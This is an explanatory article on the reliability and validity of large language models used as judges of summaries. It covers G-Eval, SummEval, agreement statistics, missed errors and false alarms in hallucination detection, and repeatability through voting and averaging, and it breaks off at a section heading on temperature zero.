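# How reliable are large language models as judges of summaries?

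## How does a language model judge a summary?

Automatic summarisation is the use of a computer to condense a source document into a shorter text that keeps what matters. Developers of summarisation systems need to know how good the summaries are. The traditional method is to pay people to read each source document and its summary and rate the summary, which is slow and expensive. In recent years, developers and researchers have increasingly used large language models instead. They put the source document, the summary and some instructions into a prompt and take the model's reply as the rating. This practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge", and the model is called the judge.

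A judge's ratings are useful only if they are correct and the judge would give the same ratings on another day. Evidence that ratings meet one of these requirements is not evidence that they meet the other.

### What the judge receives

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) includes an example from SummaC, a test set in which people have labeled every summary for factual consistency. A summary is factually consistent when the source document supports every statement in it. The source document in this example is an article about Migaloo, an all-white humpback whale who draws crowds as he swims up Australia's east coast. In the one-sentence summary, which is written in good English, scientists report that a humpback whale seen off Australia has been "captured off the coast of Western Isles". The article doesn't mention a capture or the Western Isles, which are in Scotland, and no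 scientists announce anything in it. Unsupported statements like these are called hallucinations, and the human label for this summary is "inconsistent".

A researcher can ask a judge to rate the whale sentence from 1 to 5 on a named quality. The choice of quality matters because the sentence might deserve a 5 for fluency but a 1 for consistency.

The researcher can also ask for a yes/no label, usually on factual consistency alone. A more detailed version splits the summary into single claims and has the judge check each one against the source. The whale sentence might give one supported claim (a humpback whale was seen off Australia) and three unsupported ones. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) describes a medical note-writing contest whose organisers did this with Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. They reported each system's share of hallucinated claims,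 and the lowest was 0.08%.

The remaining common form is a choice between two summaries of the same source, with "A", "B" or "tie" as the permitted answers. Set against a plain sentence about a white whale swimming north past Byron Bay, the Migaloo summary ought to lose. The verdict gives no indication of whether the winner is any good. A judge may also lean towards whichever text comes first, so Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had their judges read every pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the preference flipped. (Their texts were chatbot replies, not summaries.)

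Researchers can combine rating and ranking. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), each judge received a source document with six summaries, rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and then ranked all six from worst to best. The researchers hid the names of the systems and shuffled the order of the summaries each time.

### SummEval, the usual test

To check a judge, researchers compare its ratings with ratings that people gave to the same summaries. Much of the evidence on judges of summaries is based on one dataset, *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020). It contains summaries by 16 systems of 100 articles drawn at random from CNN/DailyMail, a large collection of news stories. Five crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and three experts who had written about summarisation scored each of the 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities.

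- Coherence is the quality of the sentences taken together, whether they build into an organised account of the topic.
- Consistency is factual consistency with the source article.
- Fluency is the quality of each sentence by itself: grammar, formatting, readability.
- Relevance is the choice of content. Raters took off points for redundant or unimportant material.

A summary can score well on one quality and badly on another. One system summarised a story about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, and wrote that the incident was caught on "camera camera camera". The experts gave the summary 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency.

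Raters saw the summaries in shuffled groups of five beside the article, and each group included the article's original human-written summary as a common point of comparison. The experts worked in two rounds. In the second, they could see their colleagues' scores and revisited any of their own that differed from a colleague's by more than two points. The raters were still far from full agreement, and the experts and crowd raters hardly agreed at all.

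The systems in SummEval date from 2017 to 2019, so their mistakes may differ from those of a current language model. Many of them copied heavily from the article, which tends to keep a summary consistent with it. Experts gave most of the systems an average consistency score above 4.8 out of 5, so a judge tested on these summaries sees few factual errors.

### G-Eval

Before language models were used as judges, the standard automatic measure was ROUGE, which needs a reference summary written by a person and counts the words and word sequences the two summaries share. Herserant and Guigue (2025) note in *AllSummedUp* that ROUGE has a limited ability to capture paraphrase, equivalent meaning or factual consistency. The Migaloo sentence would score points for "humpback whale" and "Australia" even though the capture is invented.

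G-Eval, which Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced in *G-EVAL*, made judging by prompt common. It needs only the article, not a reference summary. To judge coherence, for example, it works as follows.

1. The researcher writes a task introduction (the model will receive one summary of a news article and must rate it on one quality) and a definition of coherence, which Liu and colleagues took over from SummEval.
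2. The researcher adds the heading "Evaluation Steps:" and lets the model write the steps itself. For coherence the model produced three: find the article's main points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score from 1 to 5.
3. The researcher joins the introduction, the definition, these steps, the article and the summary into one prompt. It ends in a form with a blank after the word "Coherence".
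4. The model fills in the blank with a number.
5. The researcher converts the model's probabilities for the possible numbers into a weighted score.

Liu and colleagues call the second step a chain of thought, which usually means intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Here it is a generic checklist that the model writes before it receives any summary, and the model is then asked only for the score. The checklist also differs slightly from the definition of coherence, because it includes whether the summary covers the main points, which is part of relevance in SummEval.

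The fifth step is a remedy for two problems with plain scores. Models nearly always return whole numbers, even when the prompt asks for decimals, and on some tasks one number (often 3) dominates. Many summaries then receive identical scores. But a language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next word or symbol, and those probabilities hold more information than the single number that comes out. G-Eval multiplies each possible score by its probability and adds up the results:

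score = p(1)×1 + p(2)×2 + p(3)×3 + p(4)×4 + p(5)×5

Suppose the model gives a summary a probability of 0.2 for the score 3, 0.5 for the score 4 and 0.3 for the score 5. The weighted score is 0.2×3 + 0.5×4 + 0.3×5 = 4.1. If the probabilities for another summary are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, its weighted score is 4.3. The most likely whole number is 4 for both summaries, but the second has a higher weighted score.

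Probabilities were not available for GPT-4, the stronger of the two OpenAI models in the study. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the same prompt 20 times with random sampling and used the frequency of each score in place of its probability. For example, four 3s, ten 4s and six 5s again average 4.1. In the paper's illustration, the article is about Paul Merson's row with the Tottenham footballer Andros Townsend, who had come on as a late substitute. The summary wrongly says that Merson was the substitute, and its weighted score for coherence is 2.59.

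On SummEval, G-Eval with GPT-4 reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with the human ratings. (Spearman's coefficient is 1 when two sets of scores put the items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.) The ROUGE variants reached between 0.165 and 0.205, and UniEval, a smaller model trained for evaluation, reached 0.474. Most of G-Eval's gain seems to have come from GPT-4 itself rather than from the procedure's refinements. The correlation was still 0.500 without the self-written steps and 0.502 without the probability weighting, but it fell to 0.401, below UniEval's, with the older GPT-3.5 as judge. Herserant and Guigue, using other models, could not reproduce all of G-Eval's reported results.

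### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. For a judge, the simplest case is self-agreement, which is how often it returns the same verdict when given the same prompt again. Validity is how well a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. A judge of consistency is valid to the extent that its scores track whether the source supports the summary, rather than, say, how smoothly the summary reads.

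A judge that gives every summary a 4 agrees perfectly with itself, but its scores have no validity because they don't distinguish good summaries from bad ones. A judge can also be unbiased but inconsistent. If it gives a summary that deserves a 4 the scores 3, 5, 4, 5 and 3 in five runs, the average is correct, so the procedure is valid in that sense, but a single run will probably give a wrong score. Averaging several runs can correct this inconsistency, but it can't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

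Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, provide an example of high reliability with modest validity. They had 17 open-weight models rate all 1,600 SummEval summaries. They then fitted a statistical model separately to these ratings and the human ones to estimate each summary's underlying quality, allowing for the strictness of each rater and the difficulty of each of the four criteria. On a reliability index from 0 to 1, which measures how well the ratings tell summaries apart given the measurement error, the language models scored 0.948 and the humans 0.859. Yet the two sets of quality estimates had a correlation of only 0.37.

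Some of that contrast comes from the design. This type of index tends to rise with the number of raters, and there were 17 models but only eight people. The models were also small, with no more than 14 billion parameters, and the human raters included the crowd workers. When Cong and colleagues kept only the models with at least 7 billion parameters and compared them with the three experts, the correlation rose to 0.69. So the first correlation was low partly because some judges were weak and the human ratings were noisy, and neither problem was apparent from the high reliability.

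### Measuring agreement

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores move together. Pearson's coefficient looks for a straight-line relation between the scores themselves, while Spearman's uses only their ranks. Kendall's tau, also common in this field, compares pairs of items. It equals (P − Q) / (P + Q), where P is the number of pairs that the judge and humans put in the same order and Q is the number they put in opposite order. Ties complicate the formula and can mislead, because tied pairs count neither for nor against the judge, so a judge that often gives ties avoids being tested on many close calls. Liu and colleagues found that G-Eval's tau rose from 0.418 to 0.446 when they replaced its probability-weighted scores with whole numbers, although Spearman's coefficient fell.

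A judge's scores can correlate highly with experts' scores without ever matching them. If the experts give three summaries 3, 4 and 5 and the judge gives them 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is perfect, but every score is two points lower than the experts' score. *BenGER* (2026), a study of graded legal reasoning in German, makes this point about judges that are too strict or too lenient by a constant amount, and adds that a good correlation does not guarantee agreement on who passes. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges on scoring answers to questions. Of these, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 also agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with one another.

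The natural measure for yes/no labels is accuracy, the share of items on which judge and human give the same label. Accuracy can be misleading when one label is rare. If 95 of 100 summaries are consistent, a judge that labels everything "consistent" has an accuracy of 95% but catches no errors. Balanced accuracy averages the share of consistent summaries that the judge labels correctly and the share of inconsistent ones that it labels correctly. In this example that is (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, the expected score from tossing a coin.

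Chance-corrected measures deal with the problem differently, by asking how much agreement would arise if both raters handed out labels at random in their usual proportions. Haldar and Hockenmaier work through the case in which each of two raters uses one label 95% of the time. Both will land on the common label in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of cases and on the rare one in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so about 90.5% agreement is to be expected by chance. An observed agreement of 90% looks excellent and is slightly worse than chance. Cohen's kappa puts this on a scale:

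kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If observed agreement is 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05. If it is 95%, kappa is about 0.47. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) repeats the customary labels, under which a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4 is "fair", 0.4 to 0.6 is "moderate" and 0.6 or higher is "substantial". The example is realistic for summaries, since few of those in SummEval contain factual errors.

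Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It allows for any number of raters and for missing ratings, and it can weight disagreements by size, so that ratings of 4 and 5 count as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. The usual threshold for good agreement is an alpha of 0.8. Haldar and Hockenmaier show that accuracy and alpha can differ widely on the same data. When people chose between two chatbot conversations, accuracy against the majority vote was 0.827 and alpha was 0.478.

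### Single summaries and whole systems

Each of the correlations can be computed at two levels, and the results can differ widely. Summary-level correlation helps show whether to trust the judge's score for a particular summary. To compute it, a researcher correlates the judge's scores with the human scores across different systems' summaries of one source document, then averages the correlations over all documents. System-level correlation helps show whether to trust the judge's ranking of the systems. For this, the researcher averages each system's scores over all documents, then correlates the judge's averages with the human averages. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) gives both formulas.

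System-level agreement is usually higher, largely because random errors cancel in an average. Suppose a judge's rating of each summary has a random error of about one point, and system X is truly half a point better than system Y on every article. If the errors are independent and follow a normal curve, the judge will prefer Y's summary on more than a third of the articles. Averaged over 100 articles, the error in each system's score shrinks to about a tenth of a point, and the judge will almost never put Y ahead. Since a judge costs little to run, it can score many more articles than that. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) found in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* that scoring systems on the full test set (11,490 articles for CNN/DailyMail) instead of the 100 or so articles that people had rated removed around 99% of the variance in the scores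 of the automatic measures they studied.

Han and Kim measured both levels on the same items. Five judges compared replies from nine chatbots in 4,000 contests, each with one human user's vote. Nine chatbots make 36 pairs, so tau can be converted directly into the number of pairs that a judge ranks in the same order as the human votes do.

| Judge | Kappa on single verdicts | Tau on system ranking | Pairs ranked as by humans (of 36) |
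|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.889 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.889 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.667 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.667 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.167 | 21 |

The top two judges almost reproduced the human ranking, even though their agreement with users on single verdicts was no better than "fair". This is partly because one user's vote is a noisy standard, which lowers kappa for every judge. The bottom row shows the limit of averaging. It cancels only random errors, so a judge that systematically favours some systems will still favour them after any number of contests. Before collecting the verdicts, Han and Kim predicted that the median tau would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.667.

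A high system-level correlation can also make a judge look more reliable than it is, because the test was easy. The systems in a typical comparison range from poor to very good, and almost any measure can tell the poor ones from the very good ones. Deutsch and colleagues looked at the comparison researchers care about, between a new system and a slightly older one. In the papers they surveyed, the average reported improvement was half a point of ROUGE on its 100-point scale. Among systems separated by less than that, rankings by ROUGE had almost no correlation with rankings by human ratings. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) raises the same doubt about language models that judge search results, because adding more systems of varied quality can raise the correlation even if the judge cannot separate the best ones.

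How closely a judge must agree with human raters therefore depends on its use. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) observes that even a low correlation with human ratings can support confident comparisons between systems, but that the correlation must be very high to justify trusting an individual score. A developer picking the better of two clearly different summarisers can use a judge like the first two in the table, while an editor deciding whether to publish the sentence about the captured whale needs a much better one.

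## Does the judge itself hallucinate or miss errors?

LLM judges miss real errors and report errors that don't exist. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 checked sentences from summaries against the source documents. It missed 29% of the inconsistent sentences, and 30% of the sentences it flagged were consistent with the source.

A judge can also give a correct verdict with an incorrect explanation. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) has an example that can illustrate all three faults. In the source document, Neil Armstrong, 38, and Buzz Aldrin, 39, take off from the Kennedy Space Center on July 16, 1969 and land on the Moon four days later. In the summary, both men are 39 and they land on July 16, so Armstrong's age and the landing date are wrong. Suppose a judge labels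 the summary "inconsistent" and adds one of these comments.

- **Missed error:** "Armstrong was 38, not 39." This is correct, but the judge has missed the wrong date.
- **False alarm:** "The summary leaves out the Kennedy Space Center." It does, but a summary has to leave things out, and an omission doesn't make its other statements inconsistent with the source.
- **False explanation:** "The men were not both 39, because Aldrin was 38." The ages are indeed wrong, but the judge has hallucinated the reason.

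The label is correct in all three cases, so a test that checks only yes/no labels would give the judge a perfect score.

### How many errors do judges find?

Peisakhovsky and colleagues had LLM judges list every error in a summary in plain words. Their test set, FINAL, has 1,405 summaries with 2,131 errors in total, and 284 of the summaries have none. The researchers wrote the answer key by starting from an older dataset and adding about 500 errors that its human annotators had missed.

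GPT-4o then matched each judge's list with the correct one, and its matches agreed closely with those people made. Two descriptions matched if they pointed to the same information in the summary, whatever reason the judge gave, so the comment about Aldrin's age would probably count as a success.

The matches give two measures. Recall is the share of real errors that the judge found, and precision is the share of its reported errors that were real. F1 combines them and is low if either is low:

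F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The four judges were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, all large models from 2024. Claude did best, with an F1 of 0.67. It missed a third of the errors, and about a third of the errors it reported were not real. GPT-4o, given the same kind of prompt, found only half of the errors.

These results come from prompts that told the judge to reason step by step before answering. Without that instruction or any examples, Claude reported few errors, most of them real, so its recall was only 0.26 but its precision was higher (0.78).

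In FINAL, average recall fell from 0.57 to 0.42 when judges were first asked whether a summary contained any errors and were asked to list them only if they said yes. Recall fell because the judges wrongly passed many summaries at the first step and never checked them again. Precision rose, but not enough to make up for the lower recall.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues got better yes/no labels by asking for a list of errors than by asking a yes/no question. They treated a summary as inconsistent if the list had at least one entry. They suggest that having to find every error leads to a more thorough analysis. Splitting the summary into single claims and checking each one gave an average F1 of 0.55, compared with 0.60 for step-by-step reasoning about the whole summary.

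### Statements that are true but not in the source

Peisakhovsky and colleagues sorted 150 missed errors from each judge by type. For every judge, the largest group was statements that are true but absent from the source, which made up 102 of GPT-4o's 150. In the paper's example, the source reports that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary correctly adds that the asteroid was Ryugu, a detail the source does not give.

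This count doesn't prove that such statements are especially hard to catch, since they may have been the most common errors in the set. An experiment with GPT-4o provides better evidence. Annotators replaced the true additions with false ones of the same kind, such as a different British city in place of London. GPT-4o had missed all the original additions, but it caught 88.1% of the false replacements. The source supports neither version, so a judge that relied only on the source would have treated them alike. When asked about the original additions as quiz answers, GPT-4o also tended to rate them as very likely to be correct. It therefore seems to have checked the summaries partly against its own knowledge.

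Newer models still accept unsupported claims more often than contradicted ones. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tested seven models on claims about court decisions. One of them, GLM-4.7, wrongly accepted 1.18% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 9.55% of the claims that did not appear in it. The study didn't test summaries, and the gap alone doesn't show that the models relied on memory.

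Whether a true addition is an error at all depends on the definition. Ding and colleagues sort sentences by what follows from the source document and what follows only with the help of outside knowledge:

| What follows | Category |
|---|---|
| The document implies the sentence | Supported |
| The document implies that the sentence is false | Contradicting |
| The document alone does not imply the sentence, but the document plus outside knowledge does | Out-Dependent |
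| None of these | Fabricated |

One of the paper's examples is about the golfer Jack Nicklaus. According to the source, he first wore "a green jacket" in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. According to the summary, he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan who knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket may accept that sentence, but other readers can't confirm it from the source. About 9% of the sentences in the dataset were of this type, and the judges mostly labeled them as supported.

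The right definition depends on what the summary is for. Readers of a news summary may be glad to learn the asteroid's name. But if a summary of a medical consultation includes correct advice that the doctor never gave, the record is false. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* argues that checking against the source alone is unfair to human writers, because they more often add outside facts deliberately, for context, while models more often make them up. When the researchers checked claims against outside sources instead, human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average than model summaries.

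The prompt should therefore state which definition of hallucination the judge is to apply. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared two definitions using 900 answers to quiz-style questions. People had labeled an answer as a hallucination only if it contained something false. Judges that instead looked for support in a short reference answer often flagged correct answers that were more detailed than the reference. Telling them to look for false statements improved their agreement with the human labels in most cases. The seven judges included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and a judge's capability alone did not determine how strongly the wrong definition biased it.

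### Errors that are not there

Peisakhovsky and colleagues also examined 100 false alarms from each judge. They illustrate the five types with a correct summary of the asteroid story, in which "Japan's Hayabusa2 spacecraft" has landed and returned samples to Earth.

- **Missed deduction:** The judge objects that the source doesn't identify Hayabusa2 as Japanese. The source mentions a Japanese spacecraft and then the Hayabusa2 probe, and they are clearly the same craft.
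- **Omission:** The judge objects that the summary doesn't call the mission a major achievement.
- **Overlooked information:** The judge objects that the samples never return to Earth in the source, although they do.
- **Overly literal reading:** The judge objects to the word "spacecraft" because the source has "probe".
- **Invention:** The judge objects that the summary presents the landing as recent, although it only uses the words "has returned".

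Missed deductions and omissions were the most common errors. The omissions are surprising because the prompts asked only for facts in the summary that the source does not support.

Omissions can still matter. *FACTPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a plain-language summary that GPT-4 wrote of a nutrition trial. The trial tested whether people eat more healthily when they know they carry a gene linked to heart problems. The summary left out that the comparison group had received general advice on healthy eating, and without this detail, readers can't understand what the trial found. Researchers who care about such gaps should ask about them in a separate question, so that they don't get mixed up with false statements.

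### From 2024 to newer judges

The first tests on summaries written by language models gave poor results for most judges. In *TOFUEVAL*, Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) had professional linguists label every sentence in 1,479 summaries of interviews and city council meetings. Four open models had balanced accuracies between 48% and 62% on single sentences, where 50% is chance. GPT-4 reached 80% and 90% on summaries about side topics, but only 65% and 68% on summaries about the main topics of the conversation. On the main topics of the interviews, it did worse than AlignScore, a much smaller program built to check consistency.

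Side topics were easier for judges partly because the summaries contained more information from outside the source, which judges caught fairly well. Tang and colleagues did not count everyday knowledge as an error, and they suggest that the remaining additions stood out because they involved unfamiliar names and events. GPT-4o's success with false replacements fits their explanation. These results therefore need not contradict those from FINAL.

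*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports even lower figures. Its test uses 66 passages, each summarized by ten different language models. GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 56%, and the best judge, GPT-4 Turbo, had 58%.

These figures are low largely because of how the researchers chose the summaries. They ran five error detectors, including GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and kept passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. When detectors disagree on a yes/no label, at least one is wrong, so this selection guarantees many mistakes. Suppose a judge correctly labels 780 of 800 easy summaries and 110 of 200 hard ones. Its accuracy is 89% overall but 55% on the hard ones. Bao and colleagues warn that their results apply only to hard cases.

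FaithBench and FINAL also treat true additions differently. Bao and colleagues call an unsupported statement "benign" if it agrees with common knowledge and readers would accept it, and they don't count it as a hallucination when they score the judges. A judge that accepts the name Ryugu could therefore be marked right in FaithBench and wrong in FINAL.

Ding and colleagues reused the FaithBench passages with new labels and more summaries, including some by GPT-5. When scoring the judges, they left out sentences whose status was unclear, such as the one about the green jacket. The middle column of the table is calculated from the balanced accuracy and recall they report.

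| Judge | Inconsistent sentences missed | Consistent sentences flagged | Share of flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Qwen3 235B | 61% | 2% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35% | 6% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 29% | 6% | 30% |
| GPT-5 with web pages | 28% | 5% | 25% |

GPT-5 flagged only 6% of the consistent sentences as inconsistent, but 30% of its flags were wrong because there were about five times as many consistent sentences as inconsistent ones. In a collection with a smaller share of inconsistent sentences, a larger share of the flags would be wrong.

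GPT-5's balanced accuracy was 82.5% in Ding and colleagues' test, far above GPT-4o's 56% in FaithBench. Not all of the difference is progress, because Ding and colleagues scored single sentences instead of whole summaries and removed the most disputable cases. They also used GPT-5 and four other models to find possible mistakes in the human labels, which may have raised GPT-5's score slightly, although people made the final decisions.

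In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 Mini agreed with the human labels on 88.7% of the SummEval summaries and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 86.9%. A summary counted as consistent only if all three experts had rated its consistency 5 out of 5. This left 18.4% as inconsistent, so a judge that called every summary consistent would have scored 81.6%. Their other dataset, QAGS-C, is more informative because about half of its summaries are inconsistent. The two models scored 86.0% and 87.7% there, with little or no reasoning before they answered.

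The two models made different kinds of mistakes. In QAGS-C, GPT-5 Mini passed 11 summaries that were inconsistent according to both Gemini and the original human label. Two people who rechecked these cases found errors in all 11. Gemini flagged more summaries. In a sample of disputed cases from SummEval, it alone flagged 25, and the checkers agreed with it on 20. However, the checkers could see the models' explanations, which may have influenced them.

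GPT-5 dates from 2025, so the best judges available in late 2026 probably make fewer mistakes than these figures suggest. However, the source documents in these tests are short. SummEval's articles average 359 words, and half of FaithBench's passages have between 106 and 380 words.

Judges may make more errors on long documents. In *Gavel*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 language models summarise legal cases that often ran to more than 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 words. The models performed worse as the cases got longer, and they were more likely to omit key information than to hallucinate. These results are for models writing summaries, but a judge of those summaries has to work from the same documents, so an error rate measured on short news stories may understate its errors on long cases.

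### What does the judge need to see?

Some false alarms and missed errors come from what the researcher puts in the prompt. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what the prompt included for three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, and kept the rest of the set-up the same. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of labeled statements, the judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Paying for a stronger model therefore did not make up for a missing source.

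On news summaries, Kumar and colleagues found that giving the judge a correct reference summary alongside the source removed 82% of the improvement in precision that the source had brought. This is probably because two good summaries of one article can include different facts, and a judge that compares them may mistake a difference for an error. A reference did help on questions with a single correct answer.

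The judge also kept 98% of its recall when it was given only the most relevant 11% of the source text. Hiding the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 percentage points. The 11% result is encouraging for long documents, because a search program could pick out the relevant passages first. But if the search misses a passage, the judge may flag a statement that the document supports.

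Kumar and colleagues also numbered the source sentences and required the judge to cite one for each error it reported, which reduced false alarms by about 14%. A person can check these citations quickly.

### Is a correct score with a false explanation usable?

Tang and colleagues checked the explanations that six judges gave for errors they had correctly flagged. For each judge, they compared the explanations for 20 sentences with ones written by a human expert. GPT-4 explained 16 of the 20 correctly. The other judges explained between 8 and 12 correctly, so about half of their explanations were wrong. These samples are small, and GPT-4's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

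Joseph and colleagues found similar problems in a small, preliminary check of explanations about medical summaries. Mistral often discussed the original abstract instead of the summary it was supposed to rate. Llama 2 wrote long explanations that ended in the wrong conclusion. GPT-4's explanations mostly made sense, but some ignored critical errors. These models are old, and newer ones probably explain their verdicts better.

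A judge's explanation may be true of both texts and still not be the reason for its score. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), which studies judges of summaries, cites earlier research in which language models used hidden cues to answer questions but left them out of their written reasoning. A judge might likewise mark a summary down for its style and justify the low score with a minor factual error.

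Asking a second model whether an explanation is correct may not help much. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested this on explanations of why a request had been denied. Three judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness. Those ratings barely distinguished explanations that would help someone get the request approved from those that wouldn't, scoring 0.56 to 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. One of the judges scored 0.97 when asked whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved. For the Apollo summary, a comparably specific question would be "What is Aldrin's age in the source?"

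A correct score with a false explanation is still usable when only the score matters. For example, a developer who ranks summarisation systems by average score doesn't need to read the explanations, provided someone has checked the scores against human ratings.

An editor can't use the judge's explanation to correct the summary or to decide whether to trust the verdict. An editor who believes the incorrect comment that Aldrin was 38 will change his age and leave Armstrong's at 39, so the summary will have two wrong ages instead of one.

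The risk is greater when a program acts on the explanations automatically. In one of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a language model revised its answers to meet a list of requirements, using comments from a judge that had not seen the requirements. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. The share rose to 87% when the researchers told the model to revise but gave it no comments, and to 90% when they gave it an accurate list of the failures.

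## Does the same judge give the same score twice, and can others reproduce it?

A judge can give the same summary different scores even when the prompt is the same. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured this in three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3 32B. Each judge labeled the summaries in the SummaC test set as consistent or inconsistent three times, with the same prompt and settings. They compared each judge's three sets of labels using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.33 for Llama, 0.63 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Qwen, so only Qwen came close to the usual threshold of 0.8.

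Extra runs, ten labeled examples in the prompt, and an instruction to think step by step all barely changed these figures. The judge may have been inconsistent partly because the prompt listed missing key points as a type of inconsistency in summaries. The judge therefore had to decide each time whether an omission was serious enough to count.

The three judges also scored SummEval. DeepSeek and Qwen repeated their coherence and consistency scores fairly well, but all three judges had low self-agreement on fluency. Part of the reason may be that most SummEval summaries are fluent, and alpha, like kappa, can be low when one rating dominates. Stureborg and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with itself less on SummEval (0.587) than human raters agreed with one another (0.659).

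Newer judges can be more consistent. In *CARE* (2026), GPT-5 mini rated sentences from medical and scientific texts five times each on a three-step scale. Depending on the dataset and the question, it gave the same rating all five times for 63% to 90% of the sentences. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters and corrects for chance, was between 0.71 and 0.90. Ratings of factual accuracy were generally more stable than ratings of a sentence's importance, which are more subjective.

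### Voting over several runs

Verdicts vary mainly because a language model normally uses sampling, which means it picks each word partly at random, with likelier words coming up more often. A researcher can run the judge several times and take the majority verdict, or switch sampling off so that the model always picks the likeliest word. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried both on SummaC. The figures are balanced accuracies against the human labels, in percent, and ± gives the standard deviation between runs.

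| Judge | Single run | Majority of three runs | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1 ± 2.06 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8 ± 0.50 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 | 79.4 ± 0.32 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Switching sampling off made the verdicts repeatable but up to 0.7 points less accurate than an average single run. That difference is no larger than the usual variation between runs, so it could be chance. The repeatable verdicts were 1.4 to 3 points less accurate than the majority vote.

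Voting helps when the judge is right more often than not. If it labels a particular summary correctly with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the majority of three is correct with this probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If a judge has a 0.8 probability of judging a summary correctly on each independent run, the majority vote of three runs is correct with probability 0.896, so voting removes about half of the errors. If the single-run probability is 0.3, the majority is correct with probability 0.216, so voting makes the judge wrong more often. Voting raises overall accuracy if there are enough summaries of the first type.

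Switching sampling off can give a different verdict from voting, at least for a judge that reasons before it answers. Suppose such a judge can take three lines of reasoning about the whale summary. In the most likely one (40%), it overlooks the invented capture and answers "consistent". In the second (35%) it notices the capture, and in the third (25%) it notices the Western Isles, so it answers "inconsistent" in both. Without sampling, the judge follows the first line every time and is always wrong. With sampling, it is right in 60% of runs, and a majority vote over three runs is right about 65% of the time. This explanation fits DeepSeek and Qwen, which are reasoning models, better than Llama.

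Three runs may be too few for close comparisons. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of chatbot answers 50 times each. The majority verdict needed 11 runs to match the verdict of all 50 with 95% probability, and 15 runs for the least stable pairs. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, and the order of the two answers varied between runs, so some of the instability came from position. The instability was concentrated in a minority of pairs. For about three in ten pairs, the verdict never changed, while for another 28% it went against the majority in more than a fifth of runs. A researcher could therefore start with a few runs and add more only where the verdicts differ.

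For numerical scores, the equivalent of voting is averaging. If single scores have reliability r on a scale from 0 to 1, a standard formula predicts the reliability of an average over k runs:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a spaceflight problem five times each. Single scores had a reliability of 0.748, and the average of five had a reliability of 0.937, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. By the same formula, averaging ten scores would raise reliability only to 0.967.

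Scoring the same summary repeatedly does not remove a judge's biases. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that each judge was too strict or too lenient in its own way.

### Does temperature zero make a judge repeatable?

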